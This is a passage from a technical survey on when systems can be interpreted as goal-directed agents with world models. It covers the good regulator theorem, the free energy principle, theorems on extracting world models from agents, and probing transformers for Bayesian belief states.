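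The causal test's results depend on which variables the observer includes. If the causal model leaves out the cheese, the mouse appears to want to be in a particular square. If a robot and the person it assists share one goal, they are classified as a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues object that the test also requires the observer to mark some variables as *mechanisms*, such as the slipperiness of the ice. Essentially the same mouse counts as an agent only if the model includes these variables. They prefer a continuous score to a yes-or-no verdict, but acknowledge that their own score may not carry over to altered environments, where the causal test is strongest.

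What counts as adapting is also partly a matter of choice. Suppose a thermostat's program reverses its output whenever ten minutes of heating leave the room colder. The program never changes, but the thermostat would still work if it were connected to a cooler. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any fixed policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in output the observer regards as meaningful. They make similar arguments about where a system ends, whether it is the source of its actions and which goals count as meaningful, and conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to such choices. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes one of these choices explicitly by requiring the system itself to adapt when the relation between actions and outcomes changes. This requirement excludes an ordinary thermostat without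 any need to consider its designers.

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but the choices needn't be arbitrary just because the result is relative to them. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, and some frames are far more convenient than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide a principle for choosing. We could then use Dennett's criterion to rank tests as well as interpretations.

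### What each proposal needs to know

| Proposal | Compares the interpretation with | The observer must know | Verdict on an ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's criterion | Prediction from the mechanism | The behaviour, and how hard it is to predict without a goal | Borderline |
| Agents and devices | A weighted list of mechanical rules | A record of behaviour, a model of the environment and a list of candidate goals | Depends on the lists and weights |
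| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | A uniform guess | The behaviour, what other policies would achieve, and a goal or a set of target variables | Scores highly for temperature |
| Causal test | The same system, or its maker, in an altered world | The relevant variables, and how the system or its maker adapts when they change | An agent only together with its designers |

Candidate goals are easier to list for animals than for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses for most animals, so an observer can often work out what a dog believes from how it behaves near unattended food. For a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Reducing training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is an obvious candidate goal, but it may only describe what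 shaped the model, just as maximising genetic fitness describes what shaped an animal and not necessarily anything the animal thinks about.

The causal test can discover a goal without a list of candidate goals, if the goal is one of the variables in the model. When a system can't adapt after training, the test requires a new training run for every change to the world. Current work on language models mostly relies on evidence that is easier to gather. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* alters the environments of an already trained agent and examines its internal states.

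## Must a system that succeeds or survives have a model of its environment?

The tests in the previous section check a system's behavior for signs of a goal. Another line of research tries to prove that any system that succeeds at something, or simply persists, must have a model of its surroundings. The meaning of that conclusion depends on the definition of "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even within machine learning, people use "world model" for predictors of future states, video generators and learned simulators. The theorems below use several other definitions, some so weak that an object as simple as a doorstop can satisfy them.

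### The good regulator theorem

According to the title of a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their regulator acts based on the state of a system, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's entropy.

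Suppose the weather is equally often cold and warm. A house is at 10 degrees in cold weather and 20 in warm weather, and turning on the heater adds 10 degrees. A regulator that leaves the heater off in warm weather and tosses a coin in cold weather keeps the house at 20 degrees three quarters of the time, and the entropy of the temperature is 0.81 bits. If it always heated in cold weather, the entropy would be zero. More generally, whenever one state leads to two different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy. A good regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state, which it can do by taking one action per state. Conant and Ashby treated the resulting rule, here "heat when cold, don't heat when warm", as a model of the system.

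This proves less than the title claims. If the house had a gas heater and an electric one, a regulator could choose between them by coin toss on cold days and still keep the house at exactly 20 degrees. It would be a good regulator without assigning a single action to each state. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex, so they showed only that some good regulators are models, as Virgo and colleagues point out. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, add that the rule could be trivial. In a house so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in any weather, the rule "never heat" is optimal, and it would count as a model of the weather even though it doesn't distinguish cold days from warm ones.

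The measure of success is also odd, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. A regulator that kept the house at 10 degrees all year would be as good as one that kept it at 20. Since the regulator sees the system's state before acting, it never has to infer or remember anything.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a related result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s for controllers that must cancel a disturbance over time. A car's cruise control, for example, keeps adding throttle while the car is below its set speed. On a steady slope, the car settles at its set speed when the extra throttle, say 30%, exactly offsets the slope, and the controller then holds that value. The stored 30% corresponds to the slope. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, a controller of this type needs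 an internal oscillation with the same period.

Baltieri and colleagues restate a later, more abstract version and separate its four assumptions:

- An environment runs by itself and disturbs a plant (here the car), which a controller observes and influences.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller's next state no longer depends on the plant.
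- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the plant and the controller.

In this setting, a model is a map from the states of one system to the states of another. Applying the map and then letting the second system take a step must give the same result as letting the first system take a step and then applying the map. Baltieri and colleagues show that the first three assumptions make the controller a model of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. Only the fourth makes it a model of the environment, and they find that assumption hard to motivate. The third assumption also excludes many real controllers, such as a cruise control that has to keep responding to the speedometer in gusty wind even while the speed is within an acceptable range.

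Reversing the map turns this kind of model into a set of beliefs. A throttle setting of 30% might go with a steep road and a tailwind or with a gentler road and a headwind. We can therefore interpret the setting as the belief that one of these two situations holds, with no probabilities attached. Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs constructed in this way update consistently, but the updates make no real use of the controller's inputs. An observation that the road is steep should rule out the gentler road. But in the model attributed to the controller, either situation can turn into the other at the next step, so both are possible again whatever the observation was. The controller is like the clock described earlier in making no real use of its inputs.

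### Beliefs from a set of safe states

The 2025 theorem of Virgo and colleagues doesn't assume that the controller stops responding to its inputs. It starts from a *good set*, which contains every combination of system state and environment state that the observer counts as success. The system is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty subset of the good set that the system and its environment never leave once they are inside it.

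Consider a thermostat in a room that warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the sensor reads "low" at 19 degrees or less, "middle" at 20 and "high" at 21 or more. A low reading switches the heating on, a high reading switches it off, and a middle reading leaves it alone. If success means staying between 19 and 21 degrees, four combinations form a regulating set:

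| Heating now | Room now | Room next | Reading | Heating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Middle | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | High | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Middle | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Low | On |

The observer now defines a belief for each state of the thermostat by listing the temperatures that occur with that state in the regulating set. "On" represents the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

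These beliefs update correctly. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 degrees and turns on the heating should expect 20 or 21. A high reading leaves only 21, and the thermostat switches to "off", whose belief includes 21. A middle reading leaves only 20, and the thermostat stays at "on", whose belief includes 20 but also 19, which is no longer possible. The set-based update rule from earlier allows this loss of information as long as the new belief includes every temperature that is still possible.

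The general proof follows the same steps. If an environment state is on an internal state's list, the pair belongs to the regulating set. The next pair then belongs to the set too, so the next environment state is on the next internal state's list. The environment states that could follow from the first list, given a particular reading, are exactly those a correct reasoner would still consider possible. The new list contains all of them, so the update is consistent. Conversely, if the lists always update consistently, no pair in the set can lead to a pair outside it.

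The observer can describe goals the same way, by listing the environment states that count as success for each internal state. Since the regulating set lies inside the good set, each internal state's belief list is contained in its goal list. Under this interpretation, the thermostat always believes that its goal is satisfied and will still be satisfied after the next step. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way.

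The good set can also concern the system itself. An animal that keeps its body temperature within a safe range is a good regulator, and its beliefs under the theorem are still about its environment. But the theorem requires the system to stay in the good set forever, so a real animal with some probability of dying at every step would have no regulating set in the literal sense. Virgo and colleagues prove the theorem only for deterministic systems, and they say that how to extend it to stochastic ones is not obvious.

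The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. If success means staying between 18 and 22 degrees, the same four combinations still form a regulating set. But so does a larger set, in which "on" goes with any temperature from 18 to 21 and "off" with any from 19 to 22. An observer who chose the larger set would attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. The observer must also know how the environment works, because the lists come from the joint dynamics of the thermostat and its environment.

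A doorstop shows how little the theorem may imply. It has only one internal state, so it can have only one belief, that the world is in a state in which the door stays open. If that belief is true now, it will be true at the next step, so keeping it is a consistent update. The doorstop therefore qualifies as a good regulator with a model. That model may even describe complicated events on the other side of the door, although the doorstop's state contributes nothing to the belief.

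At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. Success depends on the detective's changing internal state, so the lists change with the evidence and should reflect what the detective really knows. They call such systems *intertwined* with their environments, and think that most systems of interest are somewhere between the doorstop and the detective. They don't yet have a measure of how intertwined a system is.

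Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that engineers should start designing any regulator by building a model. The new theorem does not support this advice. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. An observer can attribute a model to each robot once it is built, but an engineer would learn nothing from this about how to build the next one.

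### The free energy principle

Karl Friston's free energy principle applies to things that persist, whether or not anyone has given them a task. His monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the world into four groups of variables. Internal states belong to the system and external states to its surroundings. Sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards. The sensory and active states together form a *Markov blanket* if, once we know their values, the internal states give no further information about the external ones.

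The argument then assumes that the system and its surroundings have reached a steady state, in which the probability of each combination of states no longer changes. This probability distribution serves as the model. For each blanket state, it gives an average internal state and an average external state, and the *synchronisation map* converts the first into the second. Suppose that each extra degree of warmth in an animal's skin goes with average rises of 2 degrees outside and 0.5 in some internal chemical. The map then multiplies changes in the chemical by 4, so a rise of 1 represents a belief centred on 4 extra degrees outside. The map does not exist if two blanket states have the same average internal state but different average external states.

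*Variational free energy* is the sum of two terms. The first measures how improbable the system's own states are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief attributed to the system and the correct distribution over external states given the blanket. If the belief is correct, the second term is zero. A system in a steady state tends to return to its more probable states, which lowers the first term. Friston therefore describes the system as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations and acting to keep them within expected limits.

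Virgo and colleagues see a resemblance to their own construction, because the synchronisation map comes from a steady state much as their belief lists come from a regulating set. They don't know whether there is an exact relationship.

The blanket condition can fail even when the outside world affects the system only through its sensors. The heating controller described earlier assigns a probability of 0.56 to an open window after one cold reading and 0.79 after two. The current reading is "cold" both times, so the controller's internal state gives information about the window that the current reading does not. Any system that remembers something useful about its surroundings may break the condition in the same way. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl made this argument in *Embracing sensorimotor history* (2022), and added that, under mild assumptions, the internal and external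 states are independent given the whole history of sensory and active states.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the principle on simple linear systems with noise. They found that its requirements held only for a narrow range of parameters, which excluded the asymmetries between perception and action that are normal in living things. They also objected to a central step in the argument, which assumes that the average internal state changes in the same way as internal states change on average.

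A small example shows how these can differ. Suppose noise disturbs a sensor reading, which drifts back towards zero at a rate equal to its size. An internal state moves towards the current reading at a rate equal to the gap between them. Because the internal state lags behind, its average for a given reading is half that reading. When the reading is 1, the internal state is therefore 0.5 on average and rises at an average rate of 0.5. But the reading is falling at an average rate of 1, so the average internal state for the current reading, which is supposed to represent a belief, is falling at a rate of 0.5.

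*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), by Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, raises a different difficulty. It gives counterexamples to the central lemma of an early version of the theory, and shows that where the lemma does hold, the belief attributed to the system must equal the correct conditional distribution. The theory then cannot describe a system whose beliefs start out wrong and improve, and the paper concludes that the interpretation in terms of Bayesian inference had not been sufficiently justified. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a reply by Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr, notes that the criticism concerned an early formulation, discusses how circulating flows between the groups of variables affect the argument, and distinguishes exact from approximate inference.

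In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues focused more on how people interpret the mathematics. They pointed out that statisticians introduced blankets as a tool for calculation. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables in a network that, once known, make the rest irrelevant to predicting it. The blanket's members depend on which variables the statistician included. Friston and others use blankets to mark the physical boundary of an organism or a mind, which Bruineberg and colleagues argue requires further philosophical premises that the mathematics can't supply. For example, a scientist can use a model to make inferences about an animal without showing that the animal makes inferences itself.

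Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston responded to this type of objection in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) by presenting the principle as a way to model things that look as if they are modelling their surroundings. This answers the charge of confusing a model with reality, but it also weakens the claim. On this reading, the principle, like the work on as-if agency, describes when a system can be interpreted in a certain way. It doesn't show that a persisting system must contain anything further.

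*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), a later formulation by Friston and colleagues, describes whole paths through time instead of momentary states, so it does not depend on a steady-state distribution. The internal path can then correspond to a belief about the external path, given the path of the blanket. This formulation suits systems with memory much better. The paper limits the interpretation to certain kinds of system, and distinguishes those that merely respond to their surroundings from those that look as if they infer their own actions.

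### Learning an environment's causes from an agent's choices

Both the free energy principle and the regulator theorem let an observer derive beliefs from the joint behaviour of a system and its environment. Richens and Everitt instead assume that the observer knows what an agent is trying to achieve, and ask what the observer can learn about the world from the agent's decisions. Their agent chooses an action after someone has changed its environment and told it about the change. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally for a large enough set of changes, an observer can use its choices to work out the causes of everything that affects its reward.

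The umbrella example from earlier illustrates the method. The walker's utilities are 10 for going without an umbrella in dry weather, 0 for going without one in rain, and 6 for taking one, so the walker should take the umbrella whenever the probability of dry weather is below 0.6. Suppose an experimenter turns on a rain machine with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the walker knows this. If the walker starts taking the umbrella when q reaches 0.25, then 0.75 times the natural probability of dry weather must be 0.6, so the natural probability is 0.8. The observer can infer a unique probability only because they already know the utilities. Otherwise, different combinations of probability and utilities could explain the same choices.

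Richens and Everitt's procedure mixes changes to several variables in this way to recover the probabilities and also which variables influence which. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. The theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment before it affects the reward, though Richens and Everitt expect that it could. It also requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which few systems do. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment and who must make good decisions at once.

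### Recovering transition probabilities from goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The goals vary, but the environment is fixed. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees the current state. A world model here is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

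The agent receives a goal, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps on its list, and a goal may also offer a choice between several lists. The agent needn't be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. For a transition with true probability p, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can then produce an estimate whose error is at most

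√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The procedure works by offering bets. Suppose a robot can press a faulty button that opens a door with probability 0.3, and the observer wants to find this probability. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can wave, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times, or it can beep, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times. Waving or beeping commits the robot to one of the two.

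| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Beep |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Beep |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wave |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wave |

An optimal robot switches from beeping to waving at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3 ÷ 10. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action in response to each goal, not the button presses. The proof shows that the switch always occurs near the median number of openings, which is close to the true probability times the number of presses.

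A less competent robot's choices give a rougher estimate. If its success rate only has to be at least half the best possible, it may choose the less likely option at k = 2 or k = 3, but not at k = 1 or k = 4. The switch could then occur at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, and at that depth the general bound on the error is 0.145 for a perfect robot and 0.205 for this one.

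Longer goals can compensate for poor performance. A robot that achieved only 1% of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,000 presses would give the same bound as a perfect robot with ten presses. But the bound is on absolute error, so relative errors can still be large for rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the bound for a perfect robot with ten presses would be about 0.03, three times the probability of the door opening. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing much about rare events.

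For goals that the agent must achieve at the very next step, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices don't narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability. The agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely. For example, a robot that always presses the more reliable of two buttons behaves the same way whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

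### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each agent between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and trained ten agents for each amount. The average errors in the recovered transition probabilities were:

| Steps of experience | Maximum of 10 repetitions | Maximum of 50 repetitions | Maximum of 600 repetitions |
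|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The procedure still worked well for agents with a low average failure rate, which is encouraging because real systems are also likely to fail completely on some goals while doing well on others.

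But these agents already contained explicit models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The extraction procedure had no access to these estimates, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an existing model from an agent's behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would develop one.

Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps provide about 100 samples of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples gives an average error of about 0.03, which is almost exactly the procedure's error with the longest goals. This would also explain why goals with more than 50 repetitions helped so little.

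### What kind of model the agent has

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that this cannot be true of sufficiently general agents, since training one inevitably means learning a world model. Their theorem applies only to agents that succeed at a suitable range of long goals, so it is compatible with simple robots that do a few tasks well without a model.

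The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense. The policy contains the transition probabilities in that an observer can calculate them from the agent's responses to different goals. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that the agent may not use this information to plan, and that they make no claim about what it knows. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would.

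One might also object that the choice of goals builds the conclusion into the test. Few people would ask a robot to open a door at most three times in ten attempts, and a robot that could handle every such request would obviously have information about how likely an attempt is to succeed. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof needs only a small set of these goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. But they haven't shown that ordinary competence, such as cleaning any room on request, would be enough for the proof.

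The representation theorems of decision theory can attribute false beliefs to an agent. Here the goal is given and the agent really succeeds, so the recovered model must be roughly true. Richens and colleagues also describe a version that is closer to the usual task of interpretation. If the agent is nearly optimal by the standards of its own model, whatever the real environment is like, the same procedure recovers that subjective model. The observer has to assume that the agent has such a model and pursues the goals it receives, but can then identify false beliefs. For example, if the robot wrongly believed that the door opened half the time, the observer could infer this belief from its bets.

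### Random agents and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. A random agent is harder to interpret because it may sometimes wave and sometimes beep when given the same bet, so the observer looks for the point at which waving becomes more likely than beeping. With 1,000 presses and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound for the faulty door rises from about 0.016 for a deterministic agent to 0.022 for a random one.

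The new theorem requires the failure rate to be below one half, because an agent could otherwise avoid revealing anything. If it chose between waving and beeping by a fair coin toss and then did as well as possible, it would succeed on half of its attempts. That is always at least half the best possible rate, and its choices would not depend on the probability.

Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states, proving that the transition probabilities are recoverable even if every state looks the same to the agent. The proof relies on the goals having no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit every state and try every action there, so it can achieve these goals as often as any agent could, even if it doesn't know which state it is in or when it has succeeded. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, which is which side of the bet to take.

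Cifuentes acknowledges that this makes the result less impressive than it sounds. The goals refer to states that the agent cannot see, so passing the test requires knowing about them. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent whose observations never changed could be optimal while knowing nothing about the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less, because moving at random would then no longer be optimal. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead show that an agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode how its observations change. They assume that the observer can repeatedly return the agent to a similar situation and query it again.

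### What an agent must remember

In all these extraction procedures, someone describes goals or changes to an agent and questions it about them. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to discover for itself which environment it is in. Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings with identical entrance halls. The office is down the left corridor in one building and down the right corridor in the other. The robot can choose correctly only if its memory contains something from earlier in its journey that distinguishes the buildings.

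Yamin and colleagues calculate how different the memories must be. Suppose every near-optimal route passes through the hall, a wrong turn there loses 1 unit of reward after discounting, and the robot falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.1 in each building. The distributions of its memory states in the two halls must then differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This result doesn't assume that the robot performs Bayesian updates or has a correct model, so we can draw a conclusion about its internal states without first choosing how to interpret them.

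But the memory only needs to distinguish situations that call for different actions. Two buildings with very different upper floors can share a memory state if the same turns are right in both. The three-state machine that solved Sondik's problem likewise used one state for two quite different beliefs. To recover the transition probabilities as well, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the agent's memory can predict how well each action would serve a further family of goals. They choose these goals so that an action's value is the expected value of some feature of the next state. An agent whose memory can predict all of these values can already predict those features of the next state, so the assumption already contains most of the model.

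## Do trained neural networks hold Bayesian beliefs about hidden states?

Yamin and colleagues' theorem limits what a successful agent can forget, whatever the agent is made of. In a trained neural network, researchers can record every number the network computes. These numbers, called *activations*, may encode the belief that a Bayesian reasoner would hold after the same inputs. Activations match such beliefs closely in small networks trained on artificial data, but less closely in language models, where some of the information that researchers have decoded has no detectable effect on the output.

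### Why training on prediction favours beliefs

Suppose a network is trained on many sequences of coin flips, each from a new coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before each flip, the network outputs a probability for +1, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Of the sequences that begin +1, +1, −1, 60% continue with another +1, so the network's average loss on that next flip is lowest if it outputs 0.6. This is also the Bayesian prediction of the coin counter in state (3, 2). Training therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian predictions, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it or gives it any coin's bias.

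*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for *meta-learning*, in which a network with a memory trains on many related tasks and learns to adapt to each new one. It describes the trained memory as a state machine whose states hold *sufficient statistics*, quantities that preserve everything in the data that matters for the prediction. For the coin, the counts of heads and tails are enough. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tests this on prediction tasks and on *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and one kind of system could approximately simulate the other. Simulation in the computer science sense means matching two machines' states at every step, much as an interpretation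 map does.

When the hidden state changes over time, remembering only the prediction for the next observation may not be enough to predict later ones. Consider a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and an observer who starts watching at an unknown point. After the digits 01, the next digit must be the random one. After 10, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories therefore give even odds for the next digit. But if that digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A system needs a belief about its position in the pattern to tell these cases apart, because its prediction for the next digit is the same in both.

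### The shape of the reachable beliefs

Much of the work on trained networks uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces a sequence of symbols, or *tokens*, each of which is A, B or C. In its best-known version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces a token. State 1 produces A with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075, and states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way.

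An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees A should assign 0.85 to state 1 and 0.075 to each of the others. Before the next token, the prediction step gives

state 1: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725

state 2: 0.9 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.925 = 0.11375

and state 3 has the same probability as state 2. If the token is B, we multiply these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by their total, 0.1632, gives the new belief.

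| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Seeing A turns the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one that reaches nearly to the first corner. B and C do the same towards the other corners. In the long run, the reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal, made of three shrunken copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on. The repeating pattern 0, 1, random digit doesn't produce a fractal. It has only seven reachable beliefs, because a few digits are enough to reveal the position.

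### Reading beliefs from a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looks for this fractal in a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its results to that list. The transformer in this paper had four layers and 64 numbers per position, and it processed sequences of up to ten tokens. It was trained only to predict the next token of Mess3.

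Shai and colleagues then calculated the correct belief after every possible sequence and fitted a linear map from the activations to these beliefs:

belief ≈ W × activations + c

The matrix W and the constants c are the same for all sequences. A fitted map of this kind is called a *linear probe*. When they plotted the probe's outputs, the fractal appeared. The probe's average squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02.

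A regression from 64 numbers to three could fit well by accident, so the paper reports several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the same beliefs were assigned to the wrong sequences, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

However, a test on Mess3 cannot separate beliefs from next-token predictions, because the belief can be calculated from the three predictions. The probability that the next token is A, for example, is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and similar formulas hold for B and C. A better test used a second process, which produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this process, many of which give identical predictions for the next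 digit. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the decoded beliefs, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%.

For this process, no single layer contained the full set of beliefs, and Shai and colleagues recovered them only by joining the activations of all the layers into one list. They expected the last layer to lose some distinctions, since it only has to produce the next prediction. But a regression also fits more easily when it has more inputs, and they describe the shuffling and cross-validation checks only for Mess3.

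A failed probe would not have shown that the beliefs were absent, because a hand-built transformer solves the same task perfectly without representing them linearly. A successful probe also doesn't single out one hidden process, because infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same tokens. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn beliefs about the smallest of these processes.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

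Bayesian filtering calculates each belief from the previous one. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and combines them through *attention*, which adds up contributions from the current and earlier positions with weights that are never negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 get round this difference. They found that attention comes close to the following sum:

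starting belief + the sum, over every token so far, of (what that token alone implies about the current state − starting belief)

In one experiment, the process stayed in its state with probability 0.7 and produced the state's favourite token with probability 0.6. A single A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. Each further step into the past multiplies the correction by 0.55, because the state may have changed since. After two As, the sum is

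0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747

while the exact belief is 0.735. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93 but the exact belief approaches only 0.82, because the sum treats each token as if the others had not already made state 1 likely. (These figures use the formula that Piotrowski and colleagues write in terms of probabilities. Their matrix version gives smaller corrections in the same directions.) A later step in the network, which handles each position separately, bends these sums into nearly correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues do not yet have a full mathematical description of that step.

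Their account also predicts that transformers with only one set of weights, or *attention head*, will learn some processes poorly. If a process leaves its state more than two thirds of the time, an A makes state 1 less likely at the next step, more likely at the one after, and so on. The corrections should therefore alternate in sign, which a single head cannot achieve because its weights are never negative. Transformers with one head did learn these processes poorly, and adding a second head produced the predicted pattern. This is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a good probe alone, although it comes from very small networks and one family of processes.

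### Why a transformer is an awkward machine

A recurrent network, which replaces its state at each input, is a machine in the sense of Virgo and colleagues. A transformer fits that definition less easily. Attention can use any earlier position, so the activations at the tenth token depend on more than the new token and the activations at the ninth. If we take the residual stream at the latest position as the state, the current state and the new token may not determine the next state.

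If we instead count everything the network has computed so far as its state, every history is a different state, as in the thermostat that records all its readings. For any model, an observer could then attach to each history the belief that Bayes' rule gives, and the consistency equation would hold. The experiments of Shai and colleagues are informative because they also require one linear map to recover every belief from a fairly short list of numbers.

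If a probe were accurate after every sequence, the beliefs it decoded would also update correctly, because the correct beliefs follow Bayes' rule from one token to the next. A low average error therefore suggests that the decoded beliefs update approximately correctly on the sequences tested. But a low error doesn't show that the network calculates each belief from the previous one, and in Piotrowski's transformers the first stage of the calculation uses the individual tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their network contains a mechanism for Bayesian updating.

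### Several hidden states at once

Real data usually depends on many hidden variables. A belief about five processes with three states each could require a probability for each of the 243 combinations, or 242 independent numbers. If the beliefs about different processes never become correlated, ten numbers are enough, two for each process. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used training data that combined the outputs of five such processes into a single token with 432 possible values, so the tokens did not reveal the separate parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own nearly separate pair of dimensions. Much wider networks gave similar results, although they had ample room to represent all 242 numbers.

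The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the correct beliefs correlated. Suppose a message reports the results of two coin tosses, but half of all messages are random. After a report of two heads, the correct probability of two heads is 0.625. Each coin has a 0.75 chance of being heads, so treating the coins as independent would give 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. This is too low because the message is either genuine for both coins or random for both, which separate beliefs about each coin can't represent.

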